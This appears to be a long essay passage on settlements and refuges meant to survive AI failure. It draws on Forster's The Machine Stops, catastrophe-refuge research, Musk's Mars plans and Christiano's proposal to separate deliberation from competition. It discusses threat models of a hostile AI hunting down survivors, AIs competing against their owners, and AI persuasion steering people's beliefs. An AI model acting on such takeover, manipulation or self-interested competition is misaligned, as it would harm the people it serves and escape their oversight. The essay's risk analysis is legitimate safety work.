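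Then faults appear in the music, the fruit and the beds. LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* recounts that they go unrepaired because the Mending Apparatus is also broken. It is part of the Machine, so both fail together. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) describes lecturers telling people to carry on without sleep, clean air or light. Finally everything stops, and the people underground die.

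HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015) reprints the passage in which Kuno, who once reached the surface, tells his mother, Vashti, as they are dying that he has met the Homeless. These exiles are "hiding in the mist and the ferns until our civilization stops". They are a failsafe settlement that nobody planned, and they survive but can't rescue anyone. Kuno believes that humanity has learnt its lesson, but the people who watched the Machine fail are dying, and the Homeless, who know how to live without it, may never find out what went wrong. A real settlement would need some way to receive a record of the failure, such as monthly printed reports, or its members' grandchildren could make the same mistake.

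### Questions for the founders

The stories raise four questions that the founders of a real settlement would have to answer.

- How much contact should there be? The founders can't erase a visitor's memory, so anyone who comes and goes will carry ideas both ways. They could ban visits, confine trade to a market at the border, or send a delegation out every 25 years to see how the rest of the world is doing. A fixed date has an advantage over waiting for a rebel like Alvin, because the town would go and look even if everyone was content.

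- How would the residents notice stagnation? Counting inventions would be unfair to a small town, and so would comparing its hospital with one that uses AI. A better sign is whether people still find and correct their own mistakes. Each generation could pick a few of the founders' beliefs, including the belief that the AI is dangerous, and look for evidence against them.

- How can the town avoid becoming an enemy? Suppose it invites 200 outsiders a year, and each tells 50 people about the visit. After twenty years, at most 200,000 people will have heard a first-hand account, which is 2% of a city of ten million. An AI that talks to everyone in the city every day could easily drown them out.

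- Who pays for the separation? Gladstone made the decision for billions of people who had no say. In Lys the cost falls on children, who will die after a normal lifetime while Alvin lives for a thousand years. If AI medicine added thirty years to people's lives, a couple who moved to the valley would be giving up sixty years of their own, and thirty more for every child they had there. The children could leave when they grew up, but if 2% of the residents left each year and nobody replaced them, a town of eight thousand would shrink to four thousand in about 34 years.

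## Refuges from catastrophe, and why a hostile AI defeats them

Forster's Homeless outlive the Machine by luck. Over the past twenty years, a few researchers have studied how to plan for such survival by building refuges, places designed to survive a global catastrophe and help civilisation recover. Most of this work deals with asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics, and much of it does not apply well to AI.

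### How few people are enough?

The economist Robin Hanson (2007) writes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that each time the death toll of a war doubles, the chance of a war at least that deadly falls by only about 25%. If that pattern holds for wars larger than any so far, most of the expected deaths from war come from the very largest ones.

Whether anyone survives an enormous disaster depends on how much people differ in their ability to resist it. Let T be the world's population and S the severity of the disaster, measured as the number of people it would kill if the population were unlimited. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, the disaster kills S people, or everyone if S is larger than T. But some people may be much harder to kill because they are remote, healthy, rich or well armed. For that case, Hanson suggests that the number killed, D, follows

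1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Under this formula, half of humanity survives if S equals T, and one person in eleven survives if S is ten times T. Using figures for wars, Hanson gets about a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone if people are equally vulnerable. If their vulnerability differs, there is a one in 500,000 chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than a hundred people.

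A refuge is useful if people differ in their ability to survive a disaster, because it might raise the number of survivors from just too few to just enough. If they don't differ, Hanson sees little point in preparing for near-extinction and would try to prevent large disasters instead.

He assumes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that humanity needs 100 survivors living close together, slightly more than the roughly seventy people who, on genetic evidence, founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), reported this assumption as an argument that a refuge permanently housing 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Turchin and Green (2018), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, prefer a population between 100 and 1,000, and cite ecological studies that put the minimum at about 50 in the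 short term and 500 in the long term.

A town of eight thousand passes all these tests, but the tests are about keeping a species alive, and keeping a hospital running takes far more people. Hanson thinks a hundred people could not support industry and perhaps not even farming, so he suggests filling refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. They could take turns in the refuge and otherwise live simply in a protected region, where they would keep their skills fresh. A failsafe settlement could be that region.

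### Shelters as safety barriers

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, considers disasters that nobody has foreseen. He borrows two methods from engineers, who can't list everything that might go wrong either. One is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, engineers may limit the load to 50 tons, or even 10. The other is to build several independent barriers of different kinds, each able to prevent the failure alone. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls and sometimes a secret way out.

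Jebari contrasts this "safe fail" approach with systems that claim to be failsafe. Safe-fail engineers expect failures and try to make them less harmful, for instance by putting lifeboats on a ship. In these terms, a failsafe settlement is a safe-fail measure, because it doesn't stop the AI from making mistakes.

He also treats diversity as a safety factor, and argues that nobody can know in advance which kind will matter. If every farmer buys the same fast-growing breed of animal, one disease could kill most of the livestock. This is a reason to keep a town without AI even before anyone can say what the AI will get wrong.

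A colony on the Moon would be another barrier, but Jebari rejects it for the next few decades, largely because of the price. He starts from an estimate of $35 billion to build a base for four people and $7.35 billion a year to run it. For 80 colonists, which he takes to be the minimum for the species to persist, this comes to about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year. He says the real cost could easily be two or three times higher.

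His alternative is an underground shelter for about 150 people, with its own farm and nuclear reactor. An American Ohio-class submarine has a similar crew and costs $2 billion, so even at ten times that price the shelter would cost $20 billion. People would live there at all times, because anyone who rushed in during an epidemic might already be infected. A lottery like the one for jury service would pick most of the residents, and new ones would replace them every year or so.

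This shelter would do little to protect against a steering failure. Its residents would have spent their lives taking an AI's advice, and each year a new group would bring in the latest form of whatever had gone wrong outside. Jebari also suggests a temporary lock on the doors, perhaps triggered by a crash in global share prices, but share prices might be at a record high during a steering failure, so this trigger might not work.

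*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists what a good refuge needs. It should be isolated, secret and self-sufficient, with enough residents to repopulate the world and a stock of seeds, tools and books. Residents should be able to monitor the world outside. People who are not yet inside should be able to reach the refuge, and it should be pleasant enough that people want to live there. Ideally, it would be completely separate from Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space.

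That standard is better suited to surviving an asteroid than an AI. A sealed underground refuge may need to make food chemically and pump its waste heat into rock or groundwater, and its builders would be tempted to have an AI design and run the equipment. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns that AI-assisted engineering creates risks from shared software, and that protecting against technological threats requires containment and functional diversity as well as separation. A farming valley is much less isolated than a bunker, but its residents can understand and repair most of what they depend on.

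A refuge from disease can be even less isolated. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes research by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams on China and Western Australia, which both served as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Western Australia closed its borders to most travellers but kept exporting iron ore. This trade was fairly safe because the virus spread mainly from person to person. A settlement that copied Western Australia would let in much of an AI's influence along with the goods.

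### Beckstead's objection

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when survivors elsewhere could not.

The requirement that nobody else could do the job is easy to overlook. In the rough model of the hedge's value, u covers whether the settlers can act on their independence, but not whether others could have done the same. If others could, v is small, and the hedge is worth little even if everything goes to plan.

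Beckstead then sorts the catastrophes that other writers have proposed.

| Type of catastrophe | Examples | Could a refuge help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | No, its residents would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, enough people and skills survive elsewhere |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Very little |
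| Intense destruction | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | Only if nobody outside survives, which is unlikely |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear war | Perhaps, by keeping some people isolated with enough food |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemic or world war | Perhaps, by keeping a skilled group organised |

Even in the more promising cases, a new refuge would partly duplicate the protection that government bunkers, submarines, survivalists and isolated peoples already provide without anyone having planned it.

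### Why a hostile AI is worse than an asteroid

Beckstead argues briefly against refuges from runaway AI, on the grounds that such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Comparing an AI with an asteroid strengthens this argument.

If ten refuges each have an independent 30% chance of surviving an asteroid impact, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But a hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, can search for refuges, and a method that finds one may find them all. If there is a 95% chance that its method works on every refuge, the chance that any survives is at most 5%, and building ten more of the same kind won't help. In Hanson's terms, the AI makes people more equally vulnerable by putting extra effort into whoever is hardest to kill.

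The effects of an asteroid impact also pass. Once the dust settles, survivors can come out and plant crops, but an AI that has taken over will still be there when they emerge. Even if the refuge survives, its residents may be unable to rebuild anything without attracting the AI's attention. They would have escaped extinction but not what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment.

Turchin and Green reply that even a 1% increase in the chance of survival is worth considering, especially because nobody has a good idea how large an AI catastrophe would be. They also argue that catastrophes quickly become less likely as they get larger, so one is more likely to be small enough for a refuge to survive. The second argument is reasonable for asteroids, whose size is a matter of chance, but much weaker for a hostile AI, which could continue until it had killed everyone it wanted to.

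Turchin and Green argue more convincingly that a hostile AI might not bother to find and kill small groups in remote places, since the effort could outweigh the benefit if the groups posed no immediate risk. They concede that the AI's calculation might change over time. One of their favourite sites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with no airport, about 45 people at a scientific station and 3,000 sheep. The return trip from Réunion takes 28 days by ship.

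AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI might ignore remote people at first, but the side effects of its growing industry would eventually kill them. Suppose this industry starts by using about 20 terawatts, roughly what humanity uses today, and doubles its energy use every year. In under thirteen years, its waste heat would match the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. Kerguelen would be uninhabitable well before then. An AI that cared even slightly about people might stop sooner, but then its restraint would be protecting them more than the refuge was.

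*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a forum post, recommends being as harmless as possible, on the grounds that a god won't bother killing ants. A commenter objects that people kill a lot of ants. The commenter argues that people are safe only if they are valuable to the AI, or if killing them would take more resources than they would divert from its goals. People in a valley might meet the second condition at first, but their land would become more valuable as the AI expanded, and better machines would reduce the resources needed to clear it.

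Even so, killing everyone might be hard, as a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND's analysis of a pandemic started deliberately by an AI found that the AI would have to take further action to reach isolated communities, and that the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk. People have some protection while AI needs them to run power stations and data centres, but a patient AI could wait until robots did that work.

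Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also doubts that a superintelligence could easily kill everyone. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AIs would supply the defences he relies on, and could fail to supply any that mattered. A settlement that made its own defences would avoid this problem, but those defences would be weak. It could run a quarantine, for example, but probably couldn't develop a vaccine against an engineered virus.

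### Where the objection weakens

An ordinary refuge might be useful when a destructive failure ends by itself and no AI hunts for survivors. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of drones that receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus, and attacks people indiscriminately. People on remote islands without robots could survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition.

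Beckstead's analysis doesn't cover steering failures. He excludes harmful long-term cultural changes because people wouldn't naturally call them catastrophes and because refuges would do little about them. This exclusion is reasonable for bunkers, since a slow change never gives anyone a reason to seal one. But a failsafe settlement is meant to insure against very similar changes, by raising each generation without the AI's influence.

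Beckstead's two examples of cultural change are a decline in fertility that leads to voluntary extinction, and the rise of a totalitarian regime. His objection holds for a global regime, which would probably take over the valley as well, but a decline in fertility is different. Suppose that women in a city of ten million have 1.2 children on average, women in a valley of eight thousand have 2.3, and a stable population needs 2.1. After ten generations, the city would have about 37,000 people and the valley about 20,000. The valley would go from less than a thousandth of the combined population to about a third. This assumes that nobody moves between the two and that whatever lowered the city's birth rate never reaches the valley, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

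Of Beckstead's scenarios, a dependence failure is closest to social collapse. He argues that refuges would add little then, because many farmers, hunters and survivalists would survive anyway. After decades of relying on AI, whether this is true depends on how many people outside the refuge can still do essential work by hand. If one person in 200 can in a city of ten million, the city has 50,000 such people, and a valley with 4,000 more adds little. If only one in 20,000 can, the city has 500, and the valley has eight times as many.

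Even if skills were still common outside, the valley would have the advantage of already being organised. Beckstead thinks the strongest argument for refuges may be that they keep people, food, tools and skills together in one organised group, while other survivors struggle to find one another. In a working town, the doctors already know the toolmakers, and the council has handled bad harvests before.

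### What else the money could buy

Beckstead suspects the money for refuges would do more good if it went to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, building up the food, skills and equipment people would need after a disaster, or testing ways to increase food production quickly. He calls this a conjecture and doesn't argue for it in detail.

The same comparison applies to AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover that would kill everyone, and that a refuge would give humanity a 1% chance of surviving it. The refuge would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. Preventive work that cut the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9.9% would lower the risk of extinction by the same amount, and whenever it prevented a takeover, it would also save the billions of people alive at the time. So if both cost $20 billion, prevention is the better purchase. The refuge is better only if it is much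 cheaper, or if further spending on prevention would barely reduce the risk.

Turchin and Green accept that refuges can take resources from other useful projects, and look for ways to make refuges cheaper. Seeds, books and data could be stored on islands where people already live, and refuges could earn money from tourism or by selling places. A failsafe settlement could use the storage idea, but tourists would bring in the AI influence it is meant to keep out.

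A settlement's costs also differ from a bunker's. A bunker's residents do little for the rest of the economy, but a settlement's residents would farm, teach and make things as people do elsewhere. The main cost is what they give up by working without AI. If that were $30,000 a year for each of eight thousand people, the total would be $240 million a year, and it would take about 83 years to reach the $20 billion in Jebari's comparison. The residents would bear most of this themselves, so little of it would come out of a budget for preventing disasters. The founders' time might be a bigger loss, because the people most worried about AI are also the most likely to work on making it safe.

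## Mars and the Moon as a refuge from AI

Baum and colleagues thought the ideal refuge would be completely separate from Earth's surface. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, has wanted to build one on Mars for more than twenty years. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, told him that AI could go there too.

### A lunch at SpaceX

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, gives the fullest account of the story. It reports that Hassabis met Musk at a conference, toured SpaceX's headquarters and had lunch with him. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there. Musk was speechless, because he hadn't thought of that danger. He soon invested in DeepMind to be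 closer to the technology.

Peter Thiel, whose investment fund backed both companies, told the story differently in 2025. In his version, reported by UnHerd (2025), Hassabis said "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk went quiet. Thiel connects the remark to politics, saying that Mars was supposed to be an alternative society, but that in 2024 Musk came to believe "the socialist US government, the woke AI would follow you to Mars". Thiel says Musk gave up on the new society and put his effort into backing Donald Trump.

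In the newspaper's version the danger is a machine that kills people, while in Thiel's it is an AI with unwelcome politics, which is closer to a steering failure. The versions also differ on what followed, and Thiel's account of that is harder to believe. A remark made in 2012 can't by itself explain a change of mind twelve years later, and UnHerd notes that in May 2025 Musk was still calling a Mars colony essential to civilisation's long-term survival.

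Hassabis's account, from a Guardian interview that Fanatical Futurist (2025) repeats, supports the newspaper on the year and the lunch. He remembers Musk wanting Mars "as a backup planet", and doubts that Musk had thought much about AI by then. Musk seems to disagree. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, quotes him as writing in July 2026 that he has "always known" that dangers from Earth would threaten Mars. Both could be right, since a person can worry about wars spreading to Mars without having considered AI. All these accounts date from at least eleven years after the lunch, so they aren't reliable evidence of the exact words used.

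Fox News gives a second-hand version in which the AI accompanies the colonists instead of following them. This changes the problem greatly, because an AI that follows has to cross space, whereas one that accompanies the colonists is already running their ship.

### What distance blocks

Musk answers Hassabis's objection by saying that the journey is hard for threats as well as for people. Basenor explains that Musk thinks Mars's remoteness improves the odds of someone surviving, not that Mars would be perfectly safe. The post includes rogue AI among the threats that the journey would hold back, but Musk doesn't mention AI in the remarks it quotes.

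The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and Mars is about 55 million to 400 million kilometres away, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. The signal delays in this table are these distances divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The travel figures come from Basenor.

| | Moon | Mars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal, one way | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
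| Question and reply | 2.6 seconds | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Trip, one way | 2 days | About 6 months |
| Launch opportunities | Every 10 days | Every 26 months |

Signal delay makes it hard for an AI on Earth to control anything on the Moon or Mars in real time. If a robot on the Moon drops a panel from a height of two metres, the panel lands in about 1.6 seconds. The signal showing the slip takes 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, and a command to grab the panel takes another 1.3 seconds to return, so it arrives about a second too late. On Mars, a robot walking at one metre per second could cover more than two and a half kilometres before a correction reached it.

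An AI on Earth can still influence colonists on Mars through advice, which is useful even after a delay. A colonist who asks about a rash, a school curriculum or a marriage gets an answer within 44 minutes. If the assistants on Earth lean slightly towards caution, they can make the colonists cautious too.

Software can also reach Mars. An AI model that fills a terabyte would take about nine days to send at 10 megabits per second, and the distance would add at most 22 minutes. Once it was running on computers on Mars, it could control robots there with no noticeable delay. The colonists might well ask for a powerful AI of their own, because the signal delay would make one on Earth too slow to help in an emergency.

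Distance protects a colony much better against threats that must travel by spacecraft. Passengers with an infectious disease would usually fall ill during the six-month trip to Mars, before they could infect the colony. An armed force would also need months to arrive, and the colonists might see it coming. The 26-month gap between launch windows offers limited protection, because the windows are only the times when the trip takes the least fuel, and an AI with plenty of fuel could leave at other times.

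Mars has one advantage over a farming valley, which can't screen every visitor. Everything from outside arrives through a few antennas and landing sites, so a council could inspect it all or turn off the receivers. The Moon is a weaker case because it is two days away each way, quicker to reach than the island of Kerguelen. Distance can't block signals altogether unless people move to a galaxy that cosmic expansion carries out of reach.

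### Why a colony needs more machines than a town

A young colony can't safely turn off its receivers because it can't yet manage without help. The people in the valley can breathe the air around them, but colonists on Mars would need a supply of oxygen. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms a day, so eight thousand people would need 6.7 tonnes a day, or about 5,300 tonnes between launch opportunities. If each ship carried 100 tonnes, oxygen alone would take 53 ships. The colonists would have to make oxygen on Mars, using equipment that can't stop for long.

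If a pump breaks in a settlement on Earth, people can carry water in buckets while a foundry makes a new part. If a Martian colony needs a part it can't make just after the last ship has left Earth, it could wait 26 months for the next launch and another six for the trip. Colonists could store spares, but not for everything. Labour is also scarce, and anyone who works outdoors needs a spacesuit. All this makes automation more valuable on Mars than almost anywhere on Earth.

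AI could reduce a Mars colony's need for imports. Fox News quotes a study in which an AI-run robot chemist made catalysts for producing oxygen from Martian ores, "without human intervention". This would make the colony less dependent on Earth but more dependent on the AI. If the colonists later rejected the AI, they would have to learn to make the catalysts themselves before their oxygen ran out.

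An AI-free colony may still be possible. Submarine crews controlled their own air supply long before modern AI, and a valve that closes when the pressure drops doesn't need powerful AI. But a colony that relied on simple controls would need more people, training and spare parts, and probably more time. In 2019 posts reproduced in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits SpaceX Mars Mission 'Far More Dangerous'*, Musk was already predicting decades of hard labour and about 20 years to deliver a million tons of cargo, an amount he hoped would be enough.

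There are about nine launch opportunities in twenty years, so ships would have to carry roughly 110,000 tons at each one. At 100 tons per ship, that is 1,100 landings each time. According to Basenor, Starship, the rocket meant for this work, had launched 13 times by July 2026, and eight of those launches were successful.

### Robots first

SpaceX's plans for settling space include AI. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, describes a plan to send robots ahead to prepare the infrastructure. "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up," says Jim Cantrell, who helped start SpaceX. Musk now puts the Moon first and hopes to have a city there within ten years. Asimov's Aurorans argued over the same method. The plan's supporters have a better reason for it than comfort, because the first people to arrive on the Moon will need a sealed building.

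SpaceX has also applied to launch 100,000 satellites, partly to supply computing power for AI devices on Earth and the Moon. Cantrell explains that the company would run its most capable AI centrally instead of putting one in every robot. That saves hardware, but it means the robots could all fail together. One bad software update could affect every robot on the Moon, and if the satellites went down in a disaster on Earth, the robots would lose much of their intelligence when the colony most needed them.

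The plan may be delayed or never happen. Cantrell calls Musk's ambitions "pure insanity" in Fortune (2026), though he expects Musk to pursue them. He does think factories on the Moon are very feasible, because the soil contains aluminium and other useful minerals.

SpaceX also develops AI models and runs very large data centres. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports Elon Musk's forecast that this will happen in five years and make SpaceX a "hyper-hyper" scaler, a company that operates computing on an even larger scale than today's biggest cloud providers. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) A colony with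 that purpose would bring AI to Mars deliberately.

Colonists could switch off the robots after moving in, but they would still have the layout, machinery and repair manuals that an AI might have designed. They might also need permission to remove the AI. IBTimes UK's *'Mars Will Be Part of America'* (2026) reports Musk's statement that a Mars colony would be "part of America", so American law would presumably apply there. Even without any law, the company that supplied the ships, robots and computing would have a strong influence on the colony.

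A practical test would be to switch off every AI system, and the link to Earth, for one full 26-month gap between launch opportunities. If the colonists kept themselves supplied with food and air, they would have shown that they could run the settlement on their own. The test wouldn't show that their ideas were free of AI influence, because people who grew up with an AI tutor would still remember what it taught them.

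A more immediate problem is that the refuge may not be ready in time. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with The Economist, Musk expects people to lose control to AI within ten years. Basenor reports that he also thinks a self-sustaining city on Mars is more than 20 years away. If both forecasts are right, the colony will still depend on Earth when people lose control, and an AI will then be able to decide whether to finish it. Any independence the colonists gained would depend on that AI, much as Asimov's Settlers owed their freedom to robots. Musk's forecasts could easily be wrong, but the refuge will be ready in time only if the colony becomes self-sufficient sooner than he expects or people lose control later.

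### Copies of human knowledge

In an interview on *God Coded*, a programme from the American magazine Tablet, Musk also proposed storing knowledge away from Earth, which wouldn't require a colony. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) reports that he wants to put perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, to guard against a new dark age like the one he believes followed the fall of Rome. Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that he named uncontrolled AI, natural disasters and world war as threats to humanity in the same interview.

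Musk proposes using a laser to engrave a record of human knowledge in stone or another durable material, so that it could last for thousands of years without electricity. Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) adds that the proposal has no budget, launch date or assigned mission.

For a failsafe settlement, the best feature of engraved stone is that nobody can update it. If an AI gradually rewrote textbooks on Earth, people could compare them with the unchanged copy on the Moon. This only works if the engravers choose the texts before an AI has influenced them, or at least without its help. If an AI picks the million most important books, the engraved collection will always reflect its preferences.

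The archive would be less useful after a collapse, because people who had forgotten how to build aqueducts couldn't travel to the Moon for the instructions. They would need a lunar colony to read the archive to them by radio, or a second copy in a cave on Earth, which would be far cheaper. InternetUA points out that digital archives would also need working readers, software and instructions. A textbook alone wouldn't be enough to train a surgeon, and training is easier in a town that still has surgeons.

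### What a second population could do

A self-sufficient colony would be valuable even if it gave little protection from AI, because it would survive an asteroid or a nuclear war that ruined Earth. Musk earlier argued that a "seed of human civilization" elsewhere could shorten the dark ages after a third world war, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk*. The colony would need to be self-sufficient, because one that still needed medicines and computer chips from Earth would survive a collapse there only until its stores ran out.

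A Mars colony would also help with some AI failures. The malfunctioning drone army that Turchin and Green describe couldn't fly to Mars, and a virus that an AI released on Earth would have trouble getting there. If Earth's economy broke down because its AI systems failed, colonists with separate systems could radio instructions for running a power station by hand. They couldn't send many engineers, and any they sent might take more than two years to arrive. If a hostile superintelligence emerged on Earth, the colony would have more warning but little other protection.

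The Oxford blog Practical Ethics calls space refuges "not crazy" but leaves open whether they are the best use of the money. It says Musk's work might make them practical enough to be a rational choice. Jebari's cost estimate for a Moon colony shows how far prices would have to fall. Protection against AI would be a bonus on top of the colony's other benefits, and it would be hard to justify the cost for that protection alone.

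More settlements could also make the AI risk worse, because each is another place where someone might build a dangerous AI. Suppose Earth has a 5% chance of failing to stop such a project, and four settlements each independently have the same chance. The chance that at least one of the five fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But the risk may depend on how many people work on AI rather than how many places they work in. If the same researchers spread out, so that each of the five places had a 1% chance, the total would still be about 5%.

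Which calculation is closer depends mainly on enforcement. A small colony probably couldn't make advanced chips for decades, which favours the lower figure. But a colony whose air supply depends on automation has a strong reason to build better AI, and its government may fear that another settlement will build it first. If Earth's governments suspected a forbidden project on Mars, their inspectors might wait 26 months for a launch opportunity and then travel for six more. A working AI could send a copy of itself to Earth in days.

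## Humans who deliberate apart while AI competes for them: Paul Christiano's proposal

Colonists on Mars would rely on distance to keep out an AI's influence. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, proposed that AI itself could keep that influence out. Trustworthy AIs would earn money, negotiate and fight on people's behalf while the people took their time deciding what they wanted. He calls this "decoupling deliberation from competition".

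Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean what people do to work out what they want. They think, learn about the world, talk to one another, settle disagreements and look for better ways of doing all this. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, advertising, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

Competition affects what people come to want as well as what they own. It favours people who can win a fight and ideas that spread easily, and it pushes everyone to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. People free to deliberate would hand over a decision only if they trusted the AI's judgement more than their own.

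Suppose half the towns in a country, with half its economy, keep a weekly day of rest and grow by 2% a year while the other towns grow by 3%. After a century, the towns that rest will have about 27% of the economy, even if nobody argues against rest. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, the same shift would take ten years. The result would look like a steering failure, although every AI might have done exactly what its owner asked.

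### Alice and Bob

Christiano uses two rivals, Alice and Bob, to explain the plan. Neither yet knows what they ultimately want, and they could agree to stop competing until they know. He thinks this is a lot to ask, because they would have to stop economic development as well as fighting. Any factory Alice built in the meantime might give her an advantage later. They could instead compete first and deliberate afterwards, but years of competing would change them both.

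If they could trust their AIs, they could do both at once. Before Alice decides whether she wants forests or cathedrals, her AI can acquire land and money useful for either, defend them against Bob's AI, and wait for instructions. Before long, Alice's own efforts would make so little difference to the contest that she could ignore it and spend all her time thinking.

In 2021 Christiano expected explosive economic growth and technology close to its limits within 50 to 100 years, perhaps much sooner. Yet he wants people to live recognisable lives through this, with less hunger and illness but "isolated from the incomprehensible". They would raise children, argue about morality and change their own nature a little at a time. He thinks it would be important to go slowly even if someone could become far more intelligent overnight.

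A failsafe settlement is a backup, but Christiano regards his slow community as "the main thread of the human story". He expects people to hand responsibility to AI systems some day, though not as soon as they can build them. His community would have much more power over the outside world than a farming valley, which would have little, because Alice and Bob own everything their AIs have earned.

### A wall made of AI

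Alice's insulation depends on the AI that provides it. The AI supplies her goods and defends her, so if it broke down she might be as helpless as the people in Forster's underground cells. Christiano also describes a possible case of misalignment, in which the best way to compete is to build AIs that try to win for themselves, and Alice's AI ends up competing with her.

Even a loyal guardian would have to decide what to let through. If Alice asks it to block propaganda, it has to judge whether a new history book is propaganda, and over forty years thousands of such judgements could change what she believes. She would have trouble checking them, because she wouldn't see what it had blocked.

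A commenter on Christiano's proposal points out that Alice may not know what she wants her AI to do in a strange enough situation. Suppose Bob's AI starts making thousands of copies of Bob's mind to run his businesses, and Alice's AI can keep up only by copying her mind. She has never considered whether she would accept that. Her AI can guess, or it can interrupt her and ask, which brings the competition back into her deliberation. The commenter expects people in Alice's position to be overwhelmed quickly unless something limits the competition.

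The plan therefore protects people from being steered by rivals, markets and other people's AIs, but it assumes that researchers have largely solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend. It offers no protection if the guardian AI is itself misaligned. Kaarel Hänni proposes a stricter separation that would keep AGI out altogether.

### Persuasion and the problem of meeting again

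Alice and Bob will want to talk to each other, and people need conversation to learn from one another and settle disagreements. But Bob could also use conversation to mislead Alice or play on her fears, and a better AI would make him better at this. Christiano admits he has no clean solution to this problem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) cites research in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but also warns that AI could be used to control what people think.

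*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, argues that persuasion could spoil people's reflection even if alignment succeeds in a narrow sense. People who feared manipulation by someone else's AI would have reason to show their children only material that fitted their ideology. In an extreme case, society would split into isolated groups that could hardly cooperate. The post's rough guess is that persuasion is about a tenth as large a threat as more standard alignment failures.

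Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob deliberate apart, possibly for a very long time. They could still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other. He also suggests that they agree not to manipulate each other or race ahead. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the proposal with Christiano in the comments, says that almost nobody is working on how to define manipulation or enforce such an agreement.

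When separated groups meet again, either may have turned hostile. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob's group has become hostile. She can't learn anything from a friendly greeting, since a hostile group would send one too. Christiano suggests that the groups could share details of their history. If 90% of sincere groups would open their records, and 30% of hostile groups could produce convincing fakes, then seeing good records would lower Alice's estimate to about 3.6%. If AI let every hostile group fake its records perfectly, seeing good records would not reassure her, and her estimate would be about 11%.

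More groups make this harder. If ten isolated towns each had an independent 10% chance of turning hostile, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. A town that came back with a sincere warning about the AI would also face suspicion, and might persuade nobody even if its people had thought carefully for fifty years.

Alice and Bob would do best to make some promises early. While neither knows who will end up more powerful, both have a reason to agree that the winner will treat the loser with respect. If their AIs compete faster than the two of them negotiate, Alice or Bob may be far ahead before they reach an agreement, and whoever is ahead will have less reason to sign. Christiano suggests a minimal agreement they could make quickly, in which both avoid learning who is winning until they have settled on something better. Similarly, the founders of a failsafe settlement could probably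 get better guarantees for their land and borders now than after an AI company has become more powerful than their government.

### Can a protected group correct itself?

Christiano also finds it scary to remove competition, because it does some good. He imagines that Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions. A third person, Charlie, is careless enough to build a misaligned AI sooner or later. Normally, more sensible people would outcompete both. If AIs protected the wealth of Bob's community and Charlie, the community could spend a fortune on something nobody really likes, and Charlie would have plenty of time to build the misaligned AI.

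Christiano's remedy is for people to notice which of their choices would make them lose in open competition, and then decide whether they stand by those choices. A town might stand by its day of rest, for example, but probably not by its decision to stop testing its drinking water. He would also allow safer kinds of competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live.

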